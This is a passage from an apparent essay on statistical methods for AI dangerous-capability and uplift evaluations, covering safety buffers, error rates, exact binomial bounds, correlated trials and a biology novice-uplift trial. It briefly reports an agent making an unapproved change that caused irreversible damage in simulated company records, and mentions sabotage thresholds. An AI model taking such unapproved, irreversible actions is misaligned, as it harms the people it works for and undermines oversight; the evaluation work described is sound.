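A model that is below the danger threshold when tested may exceed it later through better elicitation or further training. A safety buffer allows for this by setting the test's limit below the danger threshold.

If danger begins at a ratio of 2, but better elicitation could raise success with the model by a factor of 1.25 and improvements before the next test could raise it by a further factor of 1.2, the limit for the test should be 2/(1.25 × 1.2) = 1.33. The buffer between 1.33 and 2 allows for changes that the trial could not have measured. A cautious developer also needs to allow for chance in the trial, and so checks whether the upper confidence bound is below 1.33.

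Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.33 as a buffer requires almost six times as many trial participants for the same power, if the model gives no uplift. The buffer may also be too small. Project Naptime's scaffolding multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's success rate by 14, far more than a buffer of this size would cover.

The FDA sometimes reduces its estimate of the existing drug's benefit, in case the drug works less well in the new trial than it did in the old ones. But it warns against automatically halving the estimate and asks for specific reasons and, where possible, data. By that standard, an AI developer should say what each part of its buffer covers and why it is large enough, for example by citing how much elicitation has raised the scores of earlier models after release.

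### Which error rate?

Two recent recommendations on error rates seem to conflict. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power at a 5% error rate, with lenient corrections for multiple tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets an error rate of 0.5% for novel causal claims, on the grounds that false positives are a serious danger in a young field, where early studies set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse their data. It allows looser limits for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, and acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the framework as a whole.

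Which advice is more cautious depends on the null hypothesis, as with the Bonferroni correction in OpenAI's study. The table below uses one-sided tests, a threshold of 2 and a standard error of 0.286.

| Null hypothesis | Possible mistake | At a 5% error rate | At a 0.5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift | Reporting uplift when there is none | 5% | 0.5% |
| No uplift | Missing a true doubling | 22% | 56% |
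| Ratio of 2 or more | Concluding "below 2" when the ratio is 2 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Ratio of 2 or more | Failing to clear a model that gives no uplift | 22% | 56% |

If the null hypothesis is the usual one, that the model is below the threshold, the stricter rate makes it much easier to miss a dangerous model. If the null hypothesis is instead that the model is at or above the threshold, the stricter rate cuts false conclusions of safety to a tenth but causes more unnecessary alarms. The guidelines suggest equivalence testing for claims that an effect is small or absent.

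Vaccaro and colleagues are right that the common standard of 80% power is too low for safety, since it allows a 20% chance of missing a danger but only a 5% chance of a false alarm. However, their own standard sets both chances at 5%, although they argue that missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. If so, the chance of missing a danger should be the smaller of the two.

The 0.5% rate is worth considering for a threshold safety claim, but only with the reversed null hypothesis. The trial would need about 65% more participants than at a 5% rate to keep 95% power for a model that gives no uplift. Drug regulators usually use a one-sided rate of 2.5%.

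### Weighing the errors by their cost

None of these percentages follows from statistics alone. A more principled approach starts from what each mistake would cost.

Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is at or above the threshold. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit, for instance in delays and lost benefits, and a false safety conclusion costs 99 units. Correct decisions cost nothing. Concluding "safe" then has an expected cost of 99q, and refusing to conclude it has an expected cost of 1 − q. "Safe" is the cheaper conclusion only if

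99q < 1 − q, which means q < 1/100.

If a false safety conclusion is k times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should conclude "safe" only when the probability that the model is above the threshold is under 1/(1 + k). This limit is 5% when k is 19, 1% when k is 99, and 0.1% when k is 999.

This 1% limit on q is different from a test's error rate, because q also depends on how likely the danger seemed before the trial. Suppose for simplicity that the true risk ratio is either 1 or 2, and that the two seemed equally likely beforehand. With the error rates in the table, a pass at the 5% level leaves q at 6%, which is far too high for costs of 99 to 1. A pass at the 0.5% level leaves it at 1.1%, still slightly too high. If a ratio of 2 had only a 20% chance beforehand, q would be 1.6% after a pass at the 5% level and 0.3% after a pass at the 0.5% level, so only the stricter test would be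 enough.

The rule simplifies the consequences of each ratio. A ratio of 2.01 is hardly worse than 1.99, but a ratio of 10 could be far worse than either. A fuller calculation would weight each possible ratio by its consequences and include the option of running another trial before deciding.

A developer is poorly placed to set the costs itself, because it loses money from delays and lost sales while most of the harm from an attack falls on other people. If it counted only a tenth of that harm, its cost ratio would drop from 99 to 9.9 and it would accept a q of up to 9%. Campbell and Gustafson similarly want an independent party to define the margin, because researchers gain from positive results. Vaccaro and colleagues would have regulators set the thresholds that trigger closer oversight. But regulators have incentives too, because the public may blame them for a disaster but seldom for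 benefits that never arrived. Publishing the assumed costs would at least let others challenge them.

No one can reliably estimate the harm from a pandemic, and the benefits of releasing a model a few months earlier are almost as hard to value. Even so, any decision about whether to declare a model safe implies a judgment about how much worse a false safety conclusion is than a false alarm. Anyone who declares a model safe when q is 5% is acting as though a false safety conclusion is at most 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

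A decision may not need a precise cost ratio either. If q is 30%, "safe" is the wrong conclusion for any ratio above about 2.3, and if q is 0.01%, it is the right conclusion for any ratio below 9,999. The exact ratio matters only when q is between such extremes.

The objection still partly holds for the worst catastrophes. If the possible loss is so large that the ratio runs into the millions, no feasible trial could bring q low enough. The rule then favours stricter safeguards whatever the trial's result, so a developer cannot use test results to justify releasing the model without those safeguards.

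## How many trials show that a success rate is below a threshold?

Once a developer has fixed a threshold and a tolerated error rate, it can work out how many trials its claim needs. Take a threshold of 1% and an error rate of 5%. The null hypothesis is that the model's true success rate p is 1% or more, and the testers see k successes in n trials. If the trials are independent and all have the same success rate, the probability of k or fewer successes is

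P(k or fewer) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick which i of the n trials succeed. The p-value is this probability in the worst case, when the success rate is exactly 1%. The testers may conclude "below 1%" if the p-value is at most 5%. Statisticians call this an exact binomial test because it uses the actual distribution of the number of successes, not an approximation.

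If the model never succeeds, only the term 0.99ⁿ remains. It falls to 5% at n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, so the claim needs 299 trials. One success adds a second term, n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, and the sum doesn't fall to 5% until n is 473. With two successes, the claim needs 628 trials.

The matching upper confidence bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. Instead of fixing the rate at 1%, the testers look for the rate U at which k or fewer successes would have a probability of exactly 5%. With no successes, (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so

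U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small U the logarithm of 1 − U is about −U, so the bound is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. For example, 300 trials with no successes give a bound of about 1%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one success and about 6.3/n after two.

The same formula gives the number of clean trials for other thresholds and error rates.

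| Threshold | Clean trials needed at a 5% error rate | Clean trials needed at a 0.5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 52,981 |

Cutting the error rate tenfold requires only 77% more trials, but cutting the threshold tenfold requires ten times as many. A sabotage threshold of one in ten million opportunities, like the one in the last section, would require about 30 million clean trials, which is infeasible for any task that takes an AI agent hours.

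*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the figure of 2,995 for a different problem, which is how often a detector of AI-written text wrongly flags a human author. It also points out that the calculation is invalid if testers look at the results to decide when to stop, in which case they need a sequential test, or if the documents aren't independent, which may happen when they share an author.

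### Why the usual error bars fail for rare successes

Many evaluations report a simpler interval based on the normal distribution (the bell curve). Its ends lie a fixed number of standard errors on either side of the observed rate r, where the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that this formula breaks down when a model fails every time. The standard error is then zero, so the interval has no width, and ten failures in a row would seem to prove that the model can never succeed.

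The interval is also too narrow in less extreme cases. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They spread the true success rates evenly between 0% and 100%, so few of their simulated models succeeded as rarely as a safety claim requires. The error is much larger when successes are rare. After one success in 299 trials, the normal approximation gives a one-sided upper bound of 0.88%, so a developer using it would claim "below 1%", but the exact bound is 1.58%. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% has at most one success in 299 trials about 20% of the time, so the developer would wrongly claim "below 1%" that often, instead of 5% of the time.

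The approximation improves slowly as the number of trials grows. Even with 2,546 trials, a test based on it would have about an 8% chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is exactly 1%. The approximation's accuracy depends on the expected number of successes at the threshold, which is about 25 here, so a large number of trials doesn't guarantee that it will work.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a better approximation, and consider Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary. This is good advice for ordinary benchmarks, but less so for safety thresholds. The one-sided Wilson bound drops below 1% after 268 trials with no successes, but a model with a true success rate of 1% would pass that test 6.8% of the time. Clopper–Pearson keeps this error rate at or below 5% whatever the true success rate is. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities,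 with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that medical researchers have long favoured exact bounds for the same reason when studying complications that haven't yet occurred.

### Why safe models often fail small tests

The 299-trial test limits how often a model is wrongly judged to be below the threshold, but it also fails many models whose true success rate is below 1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% completes 299 trials without a success 74% of the time. A model with a rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, does so only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a model would need a success rate of about 0.017%, nearly 60 times lower than the threshold.

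Testers can raise the power by running more trials and allowing some successes. Each row below keeps the rate of false safety conclusions at or below 5%.

| Successes allowed | Trials | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 99.9% | 57% |
| 12 | 1,941 | almost 100% | 82% |
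| 17 | 2,546 | almost 100% | about 90% |

If a developer expects its model to succeed about once in a thousand attempts, 473 trials are a reasonable plan. If the model succeeds once in 200 attempts, the developer needs more than 2,500 trials for a 90% chance of showing that its success rate is below 1%. A small pilot or an earlier model can give a rough estimate of the rate beforehand. The testers have to choose a row before they start, because the error rate holds only for a fixed number of trials.

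With this test, a developer that runs too few trials mostly hurts its own chances of making the claim, whereas in a test for a significant difference, running too few can help the developer by making a real difference harder to detect.

### Were published evaluations large enough?

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presented their exact tests and power curves at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, and applied them to published evaluation data. According to their abstract, "several widely-cited evaluations" with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The abstract does not name these evaluations or give their thresholds and numbers of trials.

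Those details matter because working out a threshold from a policy claim requires interpretation. If a developer writes that a model "cannot meaningfully assist" with an attack, one reader might take that to mean a success rate below 5% and another a rate below 0.1%. Three hundred trials with no successes are five times as many as the first reading needs, but only a tenth of what the second needs. The finding means that these evaluations were too small to support their conclusions reliably. It doesn't show that any of the models was dangerous, because an underpowered evaluation can still reach the right conclusion.

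Kaur compared the sizes of eight public test suites with the number of prompts such claims require. Seven of the eight have at least 299 prompts, so a clean result on any of them would support "below 1%" if the prompts were independent. The largest has 2,100, so none could support "below 0.1%". On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, a clean result gives an upper bound of 0.57%. The suites measure different things, and one tests whether models refuse harmless requests, so this comparison is only about size.

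### What counts as a trial?

All these calculations assume independent trials, and testers can easily count too many trials. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that was more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. With prompts as the trials, the one-sided upper bound is 2.8%. Treating the responses as trials would give a bound of 0.6%, which would be wrong because 4 is the number of prompts, and one of those prompts led to trouble in about half of its responses. The rate per response, which matters more to users, can't be calculated from these figures.

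The same problem arises when an expert spends a day trying to break a model's safeguards and adapts each attempt to the model's last answer. Kaur counts the whole day as one trial. A second trial would have to start over with a different person or random seed.

Repeated runs on the same task are the most common case. Some tasks are harder than others, so if a model fails a task once, it will probably fail it again, and another run adds little information. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if every task is equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. With m runs per task, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

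design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

If a model attempts each of 30 tasks ten times, and outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs then give about as much information as 300/5.5 = 55 independent trials. If the model never succeeds, the upper bound on its success rate is about 5%, compared with 1% if all 300 runs were independent.

More runs on the same tasks would hardly help. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses the formula to show that a single group of observations with correlation ρ can never count as more than 1/ρ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million runs on one task count as fewer than two independent trials, and a million runs on each of 30 tasks count as fewer than 60.

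Researchers have found very different correlations. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents with web search the same questions 64 times each. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in simulated workspaces, reports a correlation from a pilot study. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how often agents caused irreversible damage to a simulated company's records. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied different tasks that share a source, such as variants of one maths problem or repairs to one software project.

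| What the trials in a group share | Source | Correlation | Worth of ten trials in one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question for a web-search agent (GAIA benchmark) | Mustahsan and colleagues | 0.30 to 0.77 | 2.7 to 1.3 |
| The same office task | *ClawsBench* | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| The same task with a risk of damage | Khurdi | 0.21 | 3.4 |
| The same maths template | Qiu | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| The same software project | Qiu | 0.03 | 7.7 |

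A correlation of 0.5 is therefore a realistic guess for repeated runs of one task, though it may be too high when successes are rare. Only two cases suggest this, which is too few to rely on. The lowest figure in the GAIA range comes from the hardest questions, where the model succeeded 6.6% of the time, and Khurdi's low figure also concerns rare events.

In Qiu's experiment with maths problems, ordinary error bars were misleading when many problems came from the same template. A small model answered sets of 100 problems. When each problem came from a different template, the average score varied between sets with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval, calculated as if all 100 problems were independent, contained the true score for only 51% of the sets with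 ten templates.

### How to analyse a clean result from repeated runs

The figure of 55 trials is a rough guide. Kaur warns that the design effect describes variance, so putting the reduced number of trials into a binomial formula is only a shortcut. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For zero successes in ten runs on each of 30 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5, this model gives an upper bound of 3.4%.

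The shortcut's 5% can be right, depending on how the success rates differ between tasks. Suppose the model has about a 50% chance on a few tasks and no chance on the others. The correlation can again be 0.5, but the bound is then 5.0%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits mixtures of several beta distributions, which can represent such groups of tasks. Its estimates from five trials per task closely matched those from 80 trials, but fitting the distributions requires some successes.

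A clean result contains no information about the correlation, since every outcome is the same. Resampling doesn't help either. *ClawsBench* calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from its own results, which is sensible when a model sometimes succeeds, but if every result is a failure, every redrawn set contains only failures. Testers have to estimate the correlation from other results, such as those on easier tasks of the same kind or from other models. Qiu tested this on software repair tasks by using results from 10 AI systems to predict how much the scores of 119 others would vary. For a typical system, the prediction was within 3% as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. The correlation ranged from about 0.01 to 0.07 across systems, so the prediction for a particular system can be further off.

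Testers who don't trust a correlation estimate taken from other data can count tasks instead of runs. If none of 30 randomly chosen tasks produced a success in ten runs, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of tasks that would produce at least one success in ten runs is 9.5%. The average success rate per run can't be higher than that share, so 9.5% also bounds the success rate, however correlated runs of the same task are.

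| Method for zero successes in ten runs on each of 30 tasks | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Treat all 300 runs as independent | 1.0% |
| Beta-binomial model, correlation 0.5 | 3.4% |
| Design effect, correlation 0.5 | about 5% |
| Count only the 30 tasks | 9.5% |

A better approach is to avoid the problem by using more tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of the average score into variance from differences between tasks, which shrinks only with the number of tasks, and variance from differences between runs, which shrinks with the total number of runs. For a fixed total number of runs, testers therefore get the most precise average by using as many tasks as they can. In their example of 400 runs, where tasks differ much more than runs do, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

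The original binomial test applies without correction if testers draw 299 tasks independently and run each one once. Building that many tasks is the obstacle, because experts may need weeks to build a single realistic one. If testers kept ten runs per task and the correlation was 0.5, they would need an estimated 165 tasks and 1,650 runs, based on the design effect.

Scoring mistakes also change the number of trials needed. If an AI judge detects only 80% of successes, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.8%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes 373 trials with no recorded success instead of 299. If the judge also wrongly reports a success in 0.5% of failed attempts, even a model that never succeeds would usually fail the test. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the rates of both kinds of mistake on a small calibration set, then adjusts the pass mark for those rates and the uncertainty in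 them.

### Does the claim cover these tasks or all similar tasks?

Whether 300 runs on 30 tasks can support a claim of "below 1%" depends on which tasks the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that the test could have included.

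For benchmark accuracy, the 30 tasks are fixed and only the runs vary. If every run starts afresh, the 300 runs are independent, and zero successes give an upper bound of 0.99% on the average success rate across those 30 tasks. Differences in difficulty don't weaken this bound, because for any average success rate, zero successes are most likely when all tasks are equally hard. For generalized accuracy, the choice of tasks adds uncertainty, so the bound is higher, between 3% and 10%.

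NIST illustrates the difference with 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The common method of dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions gave an interval that was valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

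Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models for estimating generalized accuracy. A simple version is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty,

where p is the probability of a correct answer, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. The analyst estimates the abilities and the spread of the difficulties together, then averages p over the whole curve to get generalized accuracy. In NIST's tests, this gave narrower intervals than averaging the scores, at the price of more assumptions.

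These models also show where the variation comes from. A group of AI models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. They answered each penguin question more consistently, but their success rates varied more from one penguin question to another. Repeating the same question therefore adds less information for the penguin set, a difference that can't be seen from the average score alone.

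Mixed models are less helpful when an AI model never succeeds. The fit keeps improving as the AI model's estimated ability falls, so there is no finite best estimate. Analysts can still estimate the spread of task difficulties from other AI models that sometimes succeed, but they must assume that the same tasks are hard for the new one. Using a beta-binomial model with a correlation estimated from other data requires a similar assumption.

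A safety claim usually needs generalized accuracy. A claim that a model rarely breaks into networks has to cover networks like the developer's 30 test networks, because an attacker won't choose from those 30. Benchmark accuracy is enough if a developer's policy defines the threshold as a score on one fixed test, or if the test includes every task that matters, such as each step of one specific procedure. Otherwise the developer also has to show that it chose the tasks in a way that represents the wider population. Thirty tasks that an engineer happened to have available are not a random sample. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study a stricter guarantee that must hold in each of several environments, and find that the number of tests depends on a measure of how far apart the environments are.

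Even generalized accuracy can hide a danger, because it is an average. Khurdi ran Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on 20 business tasks. The model caused irreversible damage on one task, where it made a change without the required approval in 5 of 32 runs. The damage rate was 16% on that task but averaged 0.8% over all 20. Testers who ran that task once would have an 84% chance of missing the problem, and they would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

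Repeated runs are therefore worth doing to support a claim that no single task has a high success rate. Ten runs without a success on each of 30 tasks limit the average success rate on those tasks to 1%, but the model could still succeed up to 26% of the time on any one of them. A developer concerned about one especially dangerous task, such as breaking into a particular kind of control system, should set a separate threshold for that task and run it about 300 times to support a claim of "below 1%".

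## How do human trials put an upper limit on uplift?

Testers can run an AI model hundreds of times on one task, but measuring uplift requires people, and one laboratory attempt can take a person weeks. Most uplift trials have therefore been small. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier evaluations on harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, and none that compared separate groups of individuals reported more than 25 people per group.

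*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to learn, with harmless materials, techniques that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

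### What a trial needs before anyone counts successes

Participants should resemble the people the claim is about. Hong and colleagues studied novices, so they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates. The results are therefore little evidence of how much a model would help a trained virologist.

The control group should have every tool that an attacker would have without the model. In this trial, it could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers, and read online forums but not post questions. The researchers blocked email, chat and AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. If they had also blocked YouTube, which both groups rated as the most helpful resource, the control group would probably have done worse and the models would have looked more dangerous.

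Secret use of AI by the control group, by contrast, lowers the measured uplift. Suppose a model doubles people's success rate from 10% to 20%. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, that group's rate rises to 12% and the measured ratio falls to 1.67. If a fifth of the group given the model also never uses it, the ratio falls to 1.5. Such noncompliance makes uplift harder to detect in a superiority test, but it makes a claim that uplift is below a ceiling easier to pass. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional use of AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

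Random assignment prevents keen or skilled people from gathering in one group. An independent statistician assigned the participants with a public source of random numbers, so that others could check the draw for tampering. When people work in teams or classes and could share a model's advice, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising at that level, for instance by assigning whole teams.

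Participants inevitably know whether they have a model, but the people scoring their work don't have to know. Two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together before the assessors saw them. The statistician and the data analysts didn't know who was in which group either.

Preregistration means recording the main outcome and the analysis before the data can influence them. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began and a detailed analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. They made some changes, such as lowering the yield required for success in the virus task after the study ended but before unblinding. For a safety claim, the registered plan must also state the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep a registry with restricted access, because a public plan could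 reveal dangerous methods.

One recommended design has three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Comparing the last two shows whether people used all the help the model could give. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for biology tasks done on a computer. On questions about molecular biology techniques, novices with models scored 25% on average, while models alone scored 49%. A novice who had copied the model's answers would have done much better than the average participant, so the uplift in the trial understates what the same model could give. This check is harder in a laboratory, because a chatbot can't do the physical work.

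### Difference, ratio or odds ratio

Besides the risk ratio and the odds ratio, researchers can measure uplift by the risk difference, which is the success rate with the model minus the rate without it.

The risk difference is the measure closest to actual harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of additional successes. In the earlier example, where a government tolerates 0.05 additional successes from 50 attempts a year, the limit on the difference is 0.05/50, or 0.1 percentage points. This limit does not depend on the success rate without the model.

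A difference in success rates measured on practice tasks doesn't carry over to a much harder real attack. In the laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the difference extended up to 6.9 percentage points. Adding 6.9 points would roughly double the control group's success rate, but it would make an attack that succeeds 0.1% of the time 70 times as likely to succeed. The ratio of success rates more plausibly carries over from an easy task to a hard one, although it could change too.

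The ratio of success rates with and without the model has a low ceiling when a task is easy. If 55% of people succeed without the model, the ratio can't exceed about 1.8 even if everyone succeeds with it, so a claim that the ratio is below 2 is true whatever the model can do. Odds ratios have no such ceiling, and they suit the regression models that researchers use to combine results across tasks.

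Neither ratio works when nobody in the control group succeeds. If 4 of 77 people had succeeded with the model and none of 76 without it, the estimated risk ratio would be infinite, with no finite upper bound. A common correction adds half a success and half a failure to each group, which gives a ratio of about 9. Adding a tenth of each instead gives about 40, so the result depends mostly on the size of the correction. The risk difference can still be used, and it would be 5.2 percentage points, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 11.

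If nobody succeeds in either group, the most useful figure is an upper bound on the success rate with the model. In one of the computer tasks, about 15 people took part, some with models and some without, and all scored zero. Even if all 15 had used models, the bound would be 18%.

Vaccaro and colleagues also apply the ratio to rubric scores, arguing that it has no units and so allows comparison between studies. A ratio of scores makes sense only if zero means no performance at all. On a scale from 1 to 9, such as the one in the 2024 RAND study, a rise from 2 to 4 is a ratio of 2. If the same scale ran from 0 to 8, that rise would be from 1 to 3, a ratio of 3.

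### The laboratory trial

Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but their only instruction was safety training and a four-hour course on using AI. They had to work out the methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Those with AI could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges.

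The main outcome was whether a participant succeeded in growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial's own test was a one-sided Fisher's exact test for uplift. Given nine successes in total, chance would put four or more of them in the model group 76% of the time if the models made no difference (p = 0.76). This is a superiority test, so the high p-value doesn't support a claim that uplift is below any ceiling.

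The counts can be retested against a ceiling with the earlier formula. The natural logarithm of the observed ratio is −0.236, and its standard error is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.651.

For a threshold of 2, whose logarithm is 0.693, the result is (0.693 + 0.236)/0.651 = 1.43 standard errors below the threshold, which gives a p-value of about 0.08.

With only nine successes, the bell curve behind this formula is a poor approximation. A more reliable check uses how the nine successes divided between the groups. If the true ratio were 2, each success would have about a 67% chance of coming from the model group, so about six of the nine would be expected to come from that group. Four or fewer would come from it 14% of the time. This calculation treats success as a rare event and is, if anything, slightly too cautious.

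| Null hypothesis | p-value, log-ratio approximation | p-value, exact split of nine successes | Does the claim pass at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 2 or more | 0.08 | 0.14 | No |
| Ratio of 3 or more | 0.02 | 0.047 | Yes, narrowly on the exact check |
| Ratio of 5 or more | 0.002 | 0.009 | Yes |

The one-sided 95% upper bound on uplift is 2.3 by the approximation and 2.9 by the exact method. At the 5% level, the trial therefore supports "below 5" and barely supports "below 3". It doesn't support "below 2", even though people with models did slightly worse than people without them. At the stricter error rate of 0.5%, the trial supports "below 5" by the approximation but not by the exact method.

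If four people in the control group had succeeded instead of five, the approximate bound would have risen from 2.3 to 3.1, and the trial would not have supported "below 3" either. These thresholds are only illustrations, chosen after the trial.

The individual tasks had more successes, so most of their intervals are narrower.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Does the whole interval lie below 2? |
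|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | No |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | Yes |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | Yes |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | Yes |
| Producing a virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | No |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | No |

The upper ends of these intervals are one-sided 97.5% bounds, slightly stricter than the 95% bounds above. The cell-growing task passes partly because 55% of the control group succeeded, which limits the possible ratio to about 1.8. Producing a virus is closer to the danger, and the data for that task are compatible with a model that triples the success rate.

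People with models did reach the cell-culture goal about six days sooner on average, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks. These results show that the trial could detect some kinds of help. They also make the trial less reassuring about the models, because people who get further in eight weeks might finish more often if they had longer, and an attacker has no fixed deadline.

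### The pooled estimate

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined data from all five tasks after seeing the results. They used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, pulls each task's estimate towards the average, and allows for differences in skill between participants. For a new task of the same kind, they estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and its prior assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that interval.

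The upper end of the pooled estimate happens to match that of the main result, but the pooled estimate concerns a single "typical" task, whereas the main result concerns finishing three tasks. If a project had three independent steps and an AI model multiplied the success rate of each by 1.42, it would multiply the success rate of the whole project by 1.42³, or about 2.9. In practice, the same people tend to succeed at several steps, which weakens this effect. The hierarchical model's estimate for the core sequence was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

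Hong and colleagues conclude that average uplift per task was probably modest and that effects above 2.6 are unlikely. This is reasonable for the five tasks they ran. I would trust it less for other tasks, because five tasks give little information about how much uplift varies between tasks, and the task that matters could be an unusual one.

### What precision costs

The trial was too small because its tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of the control group completed them. At that rate, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

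To plan a trial that can support a ceiling, testers choose the threshold θ, guess the control group's success rate p and assume that the model gives no uplift. For a one-sided error rate of 5% and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × [(1 − p)/p] × 6.18 / (ln θ)².

The 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)², where 1.645 comes from the error rate and 0.842 from the power. With p = 6.6% and θ = 2, the formula gives about 365 people per group. The table shows group sizes for other cases, rounded to the nearest five.

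| Claim | 6.6% succeed without the model, 80% power | 6.6%, 95% power | 18.8%, 80% power | 1%, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 1,065 | 1,865 | 325 | 7,445 |
| Below 2 | 365 | 640 | 110 | 2,550 |
| Below 3 | 145 | 255 | 45 | 1,015 |
| Below 5 | 70 | 120 | 20 | 475 |

At 156 hours per person, a laboratory trial with 365 people in each group would take about 114,000 hours of participants' time. If the model helped a little, with a true ratio of 1.4, the trial would need about 1,165 people per group to show that the ratio is below 2.

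The smallest group sizes in the table are optimistic. With 70 people per group and a 6.6% success rate, testers can expect fewer than five successes in each group. The exact test based on how the successes divide between the groups would then have only about 63% power, rather than 80%, to support the claim that uplift is "below 5". Testers should simulate the trial with the test they intend to use before recruiting anyone.

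Easier tasks make trials cheaper, since more people succeed. But they also lower the maximum possible uplift ratio and may be less relevant to a real attack. Another option is to count partial progress. Hong and colleagues registered an intermediate milestone for each task, and for most tasks, more people reached the milestone than finished. However, a limit on uplift in reaching a milestone is not a limit on uplift in finishing the task, so a developer would need a separate threshold for milestones.

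### The trial on computer-based tasks

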